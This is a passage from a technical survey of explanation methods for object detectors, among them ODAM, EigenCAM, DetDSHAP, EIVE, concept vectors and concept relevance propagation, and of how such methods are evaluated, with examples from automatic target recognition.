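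Detections in crowds are harder to explain. On CrowdHuman, a set of photographs with about 23 objects in each, the share in other boxes rose to 57% for ODAM, though some of this is unavoidable because the boxes overlap. The most salient point fell inside the right person's box for 95.5% of detections with ODAM but only 1.5% with D-RISE. Zhao and Chan attribute this to D-RISE's use of class probabilities, which help little when every object has the same class. D-RISE would have the same weakness with a detector whose only class is "vehicle". But when Andres and colleagues dropped the class term, D-RISE still found every battery in their pictures, so the overlap between people in a crowd probably matters too.

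Zhao and Chan also propose Odam-Train, which adds a penalty during training so that maps for the same object agree and maps for different objects differ. It cut the share in other people's boxes from 57% to 51%, but on COCO the insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7 and the deletion score worsened from 72.7 to 74.5. Zhao and Chan suspect a trade-off, since a map that separates objects perfectly can't include context that the detector uses. Odam-Train also changes the detector, so its maps do not explain the original detector.

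### Why EigenCAM cannot distinguish classes

EigenCAM needs only the activations of one layer. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, developed it for image classifiers. In practice, the analyst writes the activations as a table O with one row per location and one column per channel, and factorises it:

O = U Σ Vᵀ

The first principal component is V₁, the first column of V. It is the mixture of channels that accounts for the largest share of the layer's activity. The map, O V₁, shows the strength of that mixture at each location.

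EigenCAM does not use a class score, box or gradient, so if a scene contains a tank and a lorry, it gives the same map for both. The map highlights whatever dominates the layer's activations. In an example from *CAManim* (2023), a study of activation maps in classifiers, EigenCAM highlighted a dog when the class in question was "cat". A later principal component might have highlighted the cat, but the user would have had to choose it by hand, which would require already knowing where the cat was. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that EigenCAM does not reflect how much a region contributes to the class prediction.

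Muhammad and Yeasin regard this independence from the class as a strength. When they added adversarial noise, tiny pixel changes designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, the Grad-CAM maps changed but the EigenCAM maps stayed almost the same. EigenCAM also located objects better, with an error rate of 47.7% against 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, a standard classifier. These are good results for a method that finds prominent objects, but a map that stays the same while the predicted class changes can't show why the class changed. For the same reason, a stable EigenCAM map in snow would be weak evidence that a detector still uses the same features to recognise a tank.

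### DetDSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member gets the amount they add, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. For an image, the members are the pixels and the winnings are the detector's response. Calculating the values exactly would require running the detector on every subset of pixels, which is impossible in practice, so DeepSHAP approximates them by comparing the network's activations on the image with its activations on reference images.

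DetDSHAP adapts DeepSHAP to YOLOv5. Hogan and Aouf compute the map as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image and record the input and output of every activation function, the non-linear step after a layer.
2. Keep the candidate boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.7 with the box under study, and set the rest to zero. If the detector has several classes, set the objectness score and the score for the chosen class to one.
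3. Pass the contributions backwards through all the layers. At each activation function, multiply them by Δy/Δx, where Δx and Δy are the differences in its input and output between the real and reference images.
4. Read off the contributions at the pixels. Positive values support the detection and negative values count against it.

The ratio in step 3 reduces the effect of saturation. For example, the output of a sigmoid unit flattens out near 1. If the unit's input is 0 in the reference image and 6 in the real one, its output rises from 0.5 to about 0.998, and the ratio of the output change to the input change is 0.083. The gradient at 6 is only about 0.0025, more than 30 times smaller, so a gradient method would give the unit almost no importance.

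Applying this to YOLOv5 required two changes. First, the ratio can become very large when Δx is close to zero, so Hogan and Aouf switch to the ordinary derivative when Δx is below 10⁻⁶. Second, YOLOv5 predicts each box as a set of offsets that can be negative. A weight that makes a negative offset more negative has helped to place the box, so a special rule for the last convolutional layers gives such weights a higher contribution.

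In one example, which shows a car in snow, the map is positive along the edges of the bonnet, grille and headlights, and negative on bright patches of snow that Hogan and Aouf say mislead the detector. On VisDrone, a public set of images taken from drones, DetDSHAP gave separate maps for a motorcycle and its rider, and the rider's map followed the rider's silhouette. Grad-CAM could hardly have separated the two, because each cell of the layer it used covers 32 by 32 pixels. The distant tank of 40 by 20 pixels would fill little more than one cell.

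The analyst can also choose a box that a person drew, to study objects the detector missed. But step 2 leaves nothing to pass back unless some candidate already overlaps that box well, so DetDSHAP cannot explain a missed tank if no candidate covered it.

Hogan and Aouf tested the maps by drawing a polygon around the most important pixels and comparing it with the object's true outline, using images from their own ground vehicle. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes shares of the output back through every layer. LRP matched the outlines better than DetDSHAP overall, but it got much worse when the detector had low confidence, and DetDSHAP did not. This makes DetDSHAP useful for doubtful detections, which an operator is most likely to ask about. However, the test measures how well a map locates the object, not how faithfully it explains the detector's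 output.

### Pruning a drone's detector

DetDSHAP also assigns a contribution to every filter, the part of a convolutional layer that produces one channel. Hogan and Aouf used these contributions to shrink detectors for small drones. They added up each filter's absolute contributions over a batch of images, removed the lowest-ranked filters, trained the remaining network for a few more epochs, and then repeated the process.

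Removing 48% of YOLOv5l's parameters lowered its mean average precision on VisDrone from 23.1% to 22.1%. The time per image fell only from 6.4 to 5.7 milliseconds, because most of the removed filters were in late layers, which need less computation. On the paper's ground-vehicle images, which have one class, YOLOv5s lost 81% of its parameters and its precision fell from 70.7% to 68.8%. The drop was larger on COCO, which has 80 classes, where removing 69% of YOLOv5m's parameters lowered its precision from 44.1% to 39.1%. When LRP was used to choose the filters on the ground-vehicle images, precision dropped at once and never recovered beyond half its original level.

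Hogan and Aouf argue that a method that reliably finds dispensable filters must be assigning causes correctly. The argument has some merit, because removing a filter is an intervention on the network, unlike comparing a map with an outline. But the extra training lets the remaining filters compensate for those removed. The ranking also averages over many images, so errors in single maps could cancel out, and the pruning results therefore support DetDSHAP's ranking of filters more than its pixel maps. LRP was the only other ranking tested, so it is unclear how much better DetDSHAP is than removing the filters with the smallest weights.

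Pruning also creates a new detector, so an analyst who approved the full-size network's maps would need to make them again for the pruned version that flies on the drone.

### Cross-attention in transformer detectors

DETR and its successors offer another way to make a map. The query behind each detection is a list of numbers that the decoder updates over several layers, usually six. At each layer, the query collects information from all locations in the encoded image through cross-attention:

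A = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d )

H = A V

Q holds the queries, K and V hold two learned descriptions of each location, and d is the length of the vectors that the formula compares. Row i of A contains the weights that query i gives to the locations, and these weights add up to 1. Arranged as a grid, the row is already a map for one object. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) bases its method on these maps.

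For a given box and class, EIVE finds the query in the last layer with the highest value of class probability × IoU. It then computes an arithmetic and a geometric average of that query's attention maps from all six layers, giving more weight to layers in which the query's own prediction was close to the given box and class. The final map is the square root of the product of the two averages. With two equally weighted layers, for example, a location with attention weights of 0.05 and 0.05 gets 0.05. A location with weights of 0.09 and 0.01 has the same arithmetic average but a geometric average of 0.03, so it gets about 0.039. EIVE therefore favours locations that receive consistent attention across layers.

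Some later designs, such as Deformable DETR, let each query attend to only a few sampled points at several scales. EIVE places the attention weights at those points, enlarges the resulting grids to the size of the image and averages them.

### Does attention show what drives a prediction?

Jain and Wallace stated the main objection in the title of their 2019 paper on language processing, *Attention is not Explanation*. Xiang and colleagues accept that attention weights alone often fail to reflect the basis of a decision. One reason, shown by the formula for H, is that a location's effect depends on its value in V as well as its weight. If the turret has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, it adds 0.08 to the query. A patch of road with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 adds 0.4, five times as much, but the attention map shows the turret as four times as important.

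A second difficulty is that the encoder exchanges information between image locations before the decoder reads them. The numbers stored at the turret's position may therefore also contain information about the road beside it. A detector could then depend heavily on the road while all its cross-attention stayed on the tank. In target recognition, an attention map confined to the vehicle could wrongly reassure an analyst who was checking whether the detector relied on the background.

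The EIVE paper compares its method with five others, including D-RISE and VPS, a masking method that searches for the most informative regions. The table gives the results for the class score on the two detectors tested on every dataset. ExDark contains photographs taken in low light, and Cityscapes contains street scenes.

| Dataset and detector | Insertion, EIVE | Insertion, best rival | Deletion, EIVE | Deletion, best rival |
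|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, DETR | 0.229 | 0.238 (VPS) | 0.730 | 0.768 (ODAM) |
| COCO, Deformable DETR | 0.387 | 0.310 (VPS) | 0.321 | 0.314 (VPS) |
| ExDark, DETR | 0.392 | 0.367 (D-RISE) | 0.603 | 0.605 (D-RISE) |
| ExDark, Deformable DETR | 0.313 | 0.280 (D-RISE) | 0.307 | 0.287 (VPS) |
| Cityscapes, DETR | 0.0109 | 0.0108 (VPS) | 0.838 | 0.876 (ODAM) |
| Cityscapes, Deformable DETR | 0.235 | 0.171 (D-RISE) | 0.156 | 0.142 (D-RISE) |

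Three more detectors were tested only on COCO. Over all nine combinations, EIVE had the best class insertion score in seven and the best class deletion score in three, all of them with plain DETR. The insertion scores indicate that cross-attention has something to do with the decision, because the pixels it highlights restore detections well. The weaker deletion scores suggest that the maps leave out some evidence the detector can still use. Xiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the masking methods cover more of the context and so remove more evidence at once.

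These measurements don't settle the objection. On COCO, between 76% and 92% of EIVE's saliency fell inside the object's box. But most detectors rely mainly on the object, so a map that coloured the whole box without using the detector might also do well on insertion. Comparing EIVE with such a map would show how much the attention weights add. Xiang and colleagues didn't make this comparison or repeat the random-weights check that Petsiuk and colleagues ran on D-RISE.

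They also trained detectors with an extra penalty on attention far from the object. For Deformable DETR on COCO at one image size, saliency inside the box rose from 79% to 94%, class insertion from 0.327 to 0.357 and mean average precision from 38.2% to 39.6%. The rise in saliency inside the box is almost guaranteed, because the penalty directly encourages it. The other two gains suggest that the detector improved. But after such training, attention on the object is poor evidence that the detector doesn't use the background, because the encoder can still bring in background information.

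Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on ExDark and Cityscapes before testing EIVE on each dataset. For ExDark, they split the images at random into 5,896 for training and 1,467 for testing, so the detectors had already learned from similar dark photographs. They also explained only correct detections. The results therefore show that EIVE works on detectors trained for several kinds of scene, but not that it copes with data shift, although they mention "large domain shifts" when discussing the low-light images. Testing EIVE under data shift would mean running the COCO detector on ExDark without retraining.

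### Access, cost and resolution

The table compares the methods with D-RISE. Xiang and colleagues measured the times for Grad-CAM, EIVE and D-RISE, and the longer times for ODAM, on five transformer detectors with COCO images and an RTX 3090 graphics processor. They used only 2,000 masks for D-RISE.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per explained detection | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSmoothGrad | Gradients back to the pixels | 20 noisy copies, with a backward pass for each of five outputs | One pixel |
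| Integrated gradients | Gradients back to the pixels | One backward pass for every step along the path | One pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | One backward pass; 0.16–0.22 s | One cell of the layer |
| ODAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | One backward pass per output; 2 ms on FCOS, 0.17–0.25 s on transformers | One cell of the layer |
| EigenCAM | Activations of one layer | One factorisation, shared by all detections in the image | One cell of the layer |
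| DetDSHAP | Weights and activations of every layer | One backward pass through the network for each reference image | One pixel |
| EIVE | Attention weights and predictions of a DETR-type decoder | No further detector run; 0.04–0.08 s | One cell, or a few sampled points |
| D-RISE | Detector outputs only | 2,000 detector runs; 18–56 s | Limited by the mask grid |

The figure of 2 milliseconds comes from Zhao and Chan, who used the same type of processor. The two times for ODAM may differ because of the detectors used or what each team included in the measurement. Either way, ODAM and EIVE are fast enough to explain selected detections while an operator waits.

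A pixel-level map can still be too noisy to show useful detail. A coarse map can be adequate for a vehicle that fills half the image, but for distant targets, Grad-CAM and ODAM work better on an earlier layer with smaller cells, if the detector uses one for small objects.

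## Explanations in terms of concepts and object parts

A saliency map may highlight the lower half of a tank without showing what the detector found there, which could be the tracks, the dark gap under the hull or the mud that the vehicle churned up. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. The saliency maps for three people of different ages all highlighted the eyes, but the network had used different features, or concepts, for each person. Large irises counted towards the youngest age group, visible eyebrows and whites of the eyes towards 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles towards over 60.

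### Building a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the analyst choose a concept and define it with example images. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a vehicle detector recognises tanks by their tracks, as opposed to wheels. The method has four steps:

1. Collect one set of images that show tracks and another that show wheels.
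2. Run the detector on both sets and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, has length 1 and points towards the tracks.
4. Take a detected tank with activations a, compute the gradient of its tank score h with respect to those activations, and multiply it by the vector:

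   S = ∇h(a) · v

S is the rate at which the tank score would rise if the activations moved towards "tracks". Kim and colleagues often use random images as the second set, which gives a vector for tracks in general. If the second set shows a related concept instead, they call the result a relative concept vector.

Suppose the layer has only two channels, with average activations of (4, 1) for tracks and (1, 5) for wheels. A shortcut for step 3 is to subtract one average from the other, which Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) list among the usual estimators in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. The difference is (3, −4), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, −0.8). If the gradient of one tank's score is (0.5, −0.1), then S = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, so a move towards "tracks" would strengthen this detection. For a second tank, standing in tall grass, the gradient might be (0.1,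 0.2), so S = −0.10.

Kim and colleagues score the whole class by the share of its images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 41 of 50 tank images, the score is 0.82. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. The score ignores the size of S, so an image with S = 0.01 counts as much as one with S = 0.38.

Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even if no concept distinguishes them. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with different random images, and accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. But a vector can pass this test and still be mislabelled. If all the tracked vehicles stood on grass and all the wheeled ones on tarmac, the "tracks" vector might measure grass instead. Sorting other images by their similarity to the vector can expose this. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes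 by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the suits in the CEO photographs. The analyst could check whether tracked vehicles on tarmac rank above wheeled ones on grass, or avoid the problem by collecting images of both kinds of vehicle on both surfaces.

### Do repeated runs give the same vector?

The method needs little change for a detector. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) start the gradient from the class score of one box. For a missed object, they use the raw candidate box that best overlaps the box the user draws. They also test whether repeated fits on the same detector give the same vector.

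Mikriukov and colleagues used YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD, all trained on COCO, and fitted vectors for "head", "torso" and "legs" in ten layers of each. They fitted every vector 15 times from different starting conditions, with 80 example images for fitting and 20 for validation. Their stability measure is

stability = F1 × average cosine similarity between runs

F1 measures how well the vector separates its concept from the other two concepts. They also compared three forms of vector. The full vector has a weight for every channel at every location. The second form averages the activations over locations first, which leaves one weight per channel. The third averages them over channels first, which leaves one weight per location. The table gives the highest stability that each form reached in any layer.

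| Detector | One weight per channel | One weight per location | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |

The full vector was often inconsistent between runs. In the seventh of the ten YOLOv5s layers, it separated the concepts very well, with an F1 of 0.941, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.664 (an angle of about 48 degrees). Quite different directions can evidently separate the same examples, and each could give a different S for the same tank. Using one weight per channel worked best, and this form was most stable in the sixth layer of YOLOv5s and SSD and the ninth layer of Faster R-CNN. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 example images per concept.

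They also checked the gradient in step 4 by comparing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies. In YOLOv5s, the two gave S the same sign for at least 91% of 2,136 values in every layer, though the size of S changed by up to 31% on average. Noise in the gradient therefore rarely turns evidence for a detection into evidence against it.

The conditions were easier than those in target recognition. The concepts came from people whose bounding boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels, while a distant tank measuring 40 by 20 pixels covers only 800. Averaging over all locations would mix such a tank with the rest of the scene, unless the analyst averaged only inside its box. The example images were patches of heads, torsos and legs pasted on random noise, so finding the vectors did not require separating a concept from a real background.

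Adding comparison images stabilizes the vector more than the class score. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, with N random comparison images, the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N. But the score counts the signs of S, and if S is essentially zero for many tanks, small changes in the vector keep flipping those signs however large N becomes. *α-TCAV* (2026) also distinguishes between stable vectors and unstable scores. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would support opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. Averaging the score over several runs reduces its variance in proportion to the number of runs.

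### Concept relevance propagation

A concept vector can only test a concept that the analyst has thought of. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced for classifiers, starts from the network's own channels and can turn up evidence that nobody suspected. It builds on LRP, which divides the score at every neuron in proportion to what each input contributed:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

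Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and z_j is the sum of these contributions. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2.

Suppose a relevance of 10 reaches a late layer and divides into 5 for a channel that responds to tracks, 3 for one that responds to turrets and 2 for one that responds to trees. Ordinary LRP propagates all 10 to the pixels and produces one mixed map. Concept relevance propagation sets the relevance of the turret and tree channels to zero at this layer and propagates only the 5, which gives a map for the tracks alone. It can do the same for each of the other channels.

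The channels have no names, so Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which a channel contributed most to the prediction, crop them to the relevant region and look for what they have in common. They select images by relevance because a channel can be strongly active without affecting the output. Choosing a name is still a matter of judgement, and one channel may need several names. In a YOLOv6 detector, for example, one channel responded to waves around boats, folds in blankets and the feathers of birds.

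That example comes from *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, in which Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) extended the method to detectors. They started the backward pass from the class score of one box and set the scores of all other boxes to zero. To test whether the relevance values were faithful to the detector, they switched off channels in order of relevance and measured how fast the class score fell. The best version of LRP scored 2.39 on YOLOv5 and 1.45 on YOLOv6, where higher is more faithful. Ranking the channels by activation scored at most 1.46 and 1.00, which counts against methods such as EigenCAM that use activations alone.

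The explanations still take work to read. On YOLOv6, an analyst would have to examine about 18% of the channels to account for 80% of the relevance, even with the most concise version of the method. That is about 90 channels in a layer of 512.

### Background concepts and how Dreyer and colleagues checked them

Dreyer and colleagues gave each concept a context score, which is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, averaged over images. If a concept has a positive relevance of 6 inside the box and 4 outside, its score for that image is 0.4. Like D-RISE's average maps, the score depends on where annotators drew the box.

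In the YOLOv6 detector trained on COCO, the concepts relevant to detecting people included kites, horses, beaches and surfboards in splashing water. The detector also relied partly on dogs to detect frisbees and on people to detect surfboards.

The researchers checked these findings by altering the images and the network. They first replaced or blended the backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and recorded how much each concept's relevance changed. The context scores correlated with these changes at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. They then painted a dog out of a picture with a frisbee, and the detector missed the frisbee. This test used only one picture, and the painting itself could have disturbed the detector. For a stronger check, they left the pictures unchanged and switched off the dog channels inside the network. The frisbee score fell by about 6% when a dog was present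 and hardly changed when there was none.

A 6% drop means the dog helps but is usually not essential, although it could decide a detection close to the threshold. The effect was larger for surfboards. Switching off three of the 512 channels, all "person" channels, made the detector miss the surfboard in some images. Removing "surfboard" channels had less effect on the detection of people. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Similarly, if developers had photographed a military vehicle on only one test range, the detector could depend on features of that range to detect the vehicle.

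### Why a concept vector may fail after a change of sensor or retraining

A concept vector is a direction in one layer of one network, and retraining can change what the layer's channels mean. In the two-channel example, if retraining produced the same detector with its two channels swapped, every detection would be identical, but the correct vector for "tracks" would become (−0.8, 0.6). The first tank's gradient would become (−0.1, 0.5), which again gives S = 0.38. An analyst who kept the old vector, (0.6, −0.8), would get S = −0.46 and conclude that tracks count against a tank. Fine-tuning a network usually changes it less than training a new one, but the analyst still has to measure how much a given vector moves.

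When the sensor changes, the same network produces different activations. Tracks that have just been driven may appear bright in a thermal image, while a camera shows dark metal links. A channel that separated tracks from wheels in photographs may respond to neither in thermal images, in which case the concept vector learned from photographs no longer measures the same concept.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, analyse this problem for concept bottlenecks that developers add to a trained classifier. The developers often fit the conversion from activations to concept scores on a separate dataset with labelled concepts. A result from domain adaptation theory then limits the concept error on the new data:

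E_new ≤ E_old + d/2 + Ω + λ

E_old is the error on the data used for fitting, and d measures how different the two sets of images are. Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the combined error of the best single conversion for both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate d by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, and they expect more error when the classifier can do this more easily.

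An analyst could use the test as a warning when the season or test range changes. It is less useful when the sensor changes, because almost any classifier can tell a thermal image from a photograph. The term d/2 then approaches its maximum of 1, and for a concept that is either present or absent, the bound allows any error. Schmalwasser and colleagues also assume that λ is negligible, which requires the same rule for recognising a concept to work on both sets. That is doubtful if the new sensor barely shows the tracks.

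High accuracy on the new data would not prove that the concepts had kept their meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that classifiers can do well with random, meaningless "concepts", because enough random mixtures of the activations preserve the activations' information, which the final classifier can learn to recover. A tank classifier could therefore stay accurate even if its "tracks" score no longer indicated whether an image showed tracks.

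The available measurements come from outside target recognition. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that vectors for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when fitted on different sets of images. They also cite Nicolson and colleagues (2025), who found that the direction of a concept's vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested learned concepts on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. When the surfaces changed from uniform to textured, fine-tuning brought accuracy to 91% for shape and 98.5% for size, but only 22% for colour. When they changed from textured to uniform, all the concepts transferred well, at about 90%. In target recognition, concepts based on outline might survive a change of surface appearance better than those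 based on brightness, but a radar image differs from a photograph in much more than texture.

No one appears to have published measurements of how far a concept vector moves in ATR when the sensor changes or the network is retrained. A basic experiment would use one network to fit the "tracks" vector on photographs and again on thermal images of the same vehicles, then compare the difference between the two vectors with the spread between repeated runs. If repeated runs on one sensor agreed at a similarity of 0.95, a similarity of 0.5 between sensors would be a clear sign that the vector had moved. After retraining, the old and new channels may not correspond, so the analyst would need to refit the vector and compare the values of S on the same images.

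### Parts of a target in radar and satellite images

Tracks and wheels are hard to see in many radar images, so a radar analyst may need explanations that refer to other parts. Scattering centres, the physical sources of a tank's bright points, could serve as these parts. Engineers can model each centre by its position, its strength and how its echo varies with frequency and angle. An explanation could then assign each centre a share of the classifier's score. Removing a centre's modelled echo would also leave a more realistic image than covering the centre with a black patch.

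A scattering centre does not always correspond to a part that an operator could name. A bright point may come from an echo that bounced between the hull and the ground, and it may vanish when the vehicle turns. The physical model describes only the radar image, so an analyst still has to remove a centre and run the network again to find out whether the network relies on it.

In *PAHD*, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a radar classifier that reports the "features" behind each decision. It treats every pixel of an image chip as a node in a graph, linked to its eight neighbours, and each layer combines a node's values with those of the nodes around it. The system traces the nodes that contributed most back to their pixels, colours those pixels red, and lists the most probable classes with their probabilities. The reported features are highlighted pixels, as in a saliency map,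 so the user has to work out which part of the vehicle they show.

The classifier reached 99.2% accuracy on MSTAR. Wijeratne and colleagues call this the highest result in their comparison, although one of their tables lists a rival at 99.3%. In one correct classification, the red pixels lay on the vehicle and its shadow. When the network mistook a BTR-70 personnel carrier for a BMP-2, giving the BMP-2 a probability of 46% and the BTR-70 39%, the red pixels were scattered over the background. The researchers conclude that the network often relies on the background when it makes errors, and they advise commanders to be cautious in such cases. But they show only a few examples, and a commander doesn't know in advance which classifications are wrong. Red pixels in the background would be a useful warning only if they were rare in correct classifications, and the paper doesn't report how often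 they appear there.

*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence company Raytheon Technologies (now RTX), proposes expressing explanations in the operators' own vocabulary. A surrogate network would learn to imitate a black-box recognition system from its inputs and outputs, so that analysts could apply methods that need access to a network's internals. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, would then connect the surrogate's features to terms that operators use.

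Stramandinoli and colleagues built a prototype of the surrogate but described the knowledge-graph step without building it. They adapted VGG-16 to count aircraft engines in crops from RarePlanes, a public set of satellite images, and applied Grad-CAM. The resulting maps highlighted wings, tails and engines in selected examples, but in others they highlighted irrelevant features or the edge of the image and barely overlapped the aircraft. A similar network for counting tail fins did not seem to work properly.

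The prototype also appears to have learned from the dataset's labels instead of a black box's outputs, in which case it would not learn the black box's mistakes. Stramandinoli and colleagues do not report how often the two systems agree, or any trial with operators. Even if the systems agreed closely, the surrogate could be giving the same answers for different reasons. If the black box relies on the number of engines and the surrogate on wingspan, they may agree on the training images but classify an unfamiliar aircraft differently, and the explanation would name the wrong part.

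## Testing explanations, and how the results differ between architectures

An explanation that highlights the wrong part of an aircraft can look as convincing as a correct one, so analysts need tests that do not rely on appearance. Most published comparisons of saliency maps use pointing, deletion and insertion tests, which come from work on classifiers. On a detector, deletion and insertion also need a rule for following one detection as the image changes.

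### Pointing, deletion and insertion

The pointing test counts a hit when the most salient pixel lies inside the box or outline that a person drew around the object. It needs no further runs of the detector, but large objects are easier to hit. A randomly chosen pixel would hit a vehicle that fills 40% of the image 40% of the time, but it would hit a 40-by-20-pixel tank in a 1,280-by-720 image only 0.09% of the time. The choice between box and outline also affects the score. On COCO, Petsiuk and colleagues found that the most salient pixel of the D-RISE map fell inside the box for 96.6% of detections but inside the outline for only 84.6%.

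A variant of the test measures the share of all saliency that falls inside the box. When Andres and colleagues explained detections of a robot's gripper, the brightest point of the D-RISE map was always inside the box, but only 1.1% of the saliency was. The gripper is small, and D-RISE gives irrelevant regions an average score instead of zero, so most of the saliency falls in the background.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, object to any scoring of attribution maps against object outlines drawn by people, because a map that correctly shows a network relying on the background would score poorly.

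Deletion avoids this problem by measuring the detector's response. Software removes pixels in order of saliency, runs the detector after each step and records the response f(q), where q is the fraction of pixels removed so far. The deletion score is the area under the curve:

D = ∫₀¹ f(q) dq

Suppose a detector's response to a tank is 0.8. Removing the third of the image that a saliency map ranks highest lowers the response to 0.2, removing the next third lowers it to 0.1, and removing the rest lowers it to 0. Straight lines between these points enclose an area of 0.23. A map that ranked the trees first might give 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, with an area of 0.63. The first map is better because its top pixels mattered more to the detector. Insertion instead adds pixels to an empty or blurred image, starting with the most salient, and a larger area is better.

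Both tests need a definition of f. Petsiuk and colleagues use D-RISE's similarity measure, so the response falls gradually as the best remaining box drifts away or changes class. Andres and colleagues use a stricter rule, which they call D-Deletion:

f = max over j of O_j × [C_j = C_t] × [IoU(L_t, L_j) > γ]

O_j is the objectness score of box j, C_j is its class, and C_t and L_t are the class and box of the explained detection. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.5, the response drops to zero when a box's IoU falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

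Leaving out the last bracket gives plain deletion, which fails when several objects of one class are in view. For single batteries on a crowded table, D-RISE scored 0.621 on plain deletion and 0.031 on D-Deletion. The software removed the explained battery early, but the detector still detected the others, which kept the plain deletion score high.

### Why raw scores depend on detection strength

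Suppose a detector finds the same tank with a strength f0 of 0.8 in clear air and 0.4 in haze. In both images, the response falls in a straight line to zero as pixels disappear, so f(q) = f0 × (1 − q). The deletion score is then

D = ∫₀¹ f0 (1 − q) dq = f0 / 2

This gives deletion scores of 0.40 in clear air and 0.20 in haze. The map for the hazy image appears twice as good, although both detections lose the same fraction of their strength at every step. If the response also rises in a straight line during insertion, the insertion scores are 0.40 and 0.20 as well. Higher is better on insertion, so the hazy map now appears half as good. Anyone comparing maps across conditions, for example on the pedestrian driving-video datasets PIE and JAAD, has to allow for this effect.

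Dividing each score by f0 solves the problem in this example, because both detections then score 0.5. But the division becomes unstable when f0 is close to zero. If the response fluctuates by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to the map, the ratio f(q)/f0 changes by about 0.01 when f0 is 0.8 and by 0.5 when f0 is 0.02. A weak detection may even become stronger when some pixels disappear. If its response rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the ratio is 3. An evaluator can set a minimum f0, but that excludes the doubtful detections that an operator most wants explained. Reporting f0 and the number of excluded detections alongside the scores would at least show readers how much was left out.

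The same problem arises if we count how many pixels must be removed before the detection disappears. If the detector reports only boxes with a strength above 0.3, it stops reporting the tank in clear air after 62.5% of the pixels are removed, and the tank in haze after 25%.

A raw deletion score of 0.2 may also mean different things for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, because D-RISE's similarity measure gives their detections different starting values. A YOLOv3 detection starts at its objectness score, whereas a Faster R-CNN detection starts at 1 however confident the detector is, because its box and class probabilities match themselves perfectly and it has no objectness score. Andres and colleagues limited the effect in their tests by requiring a confidence of at least 0.7, so differences in starting value alone could change their scores by a factor of about 1.4 at most.

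### When deleted pixels create unfamiliar images

Each image in Andres and colleagues' workspace set contains at most one gripper, yet D-RISE scored 0.278 for grippers on plain deletion and 0.006 on D-Deletion. The two scores differ only in the overlap condition, so the detector must have kept reporting a gripper in a box that barely overlapped the real one. The box may have drifted, or the detector may have mistaken something in the damaged image for a gripper. Either way, the plain score partly measures how the detector reacts to black pixels.

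Nieradzik and colleagues measured this effect on classifiers. Using five convolutional networks and three image datasets (everyday objects, pets and chest X-rays), they compared 14 explanation methods with two maps that ignore the network, one of random noise and one made by an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. A sound test should rank both maps below the real methods. On deletion, where lower is better, noise averaged 0.302 and Grad-CAM 0.310. The difference is tiny compared with the spread between networks and datasets, but a test that can't separate Grad-CAM from noise is of little use for choosing between similar methods. Noise came last on deletion in only 2 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset. On insertion it came last in 11, and in 12 when insertion started from a blurred image.

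The curves were also erratic. The classifier's score should have fallen or stayed level as pixels were removed, but it did so in only 65% of the steps. Nieradzik and colleagues suggest that a network may classify the blank pixels as another object.

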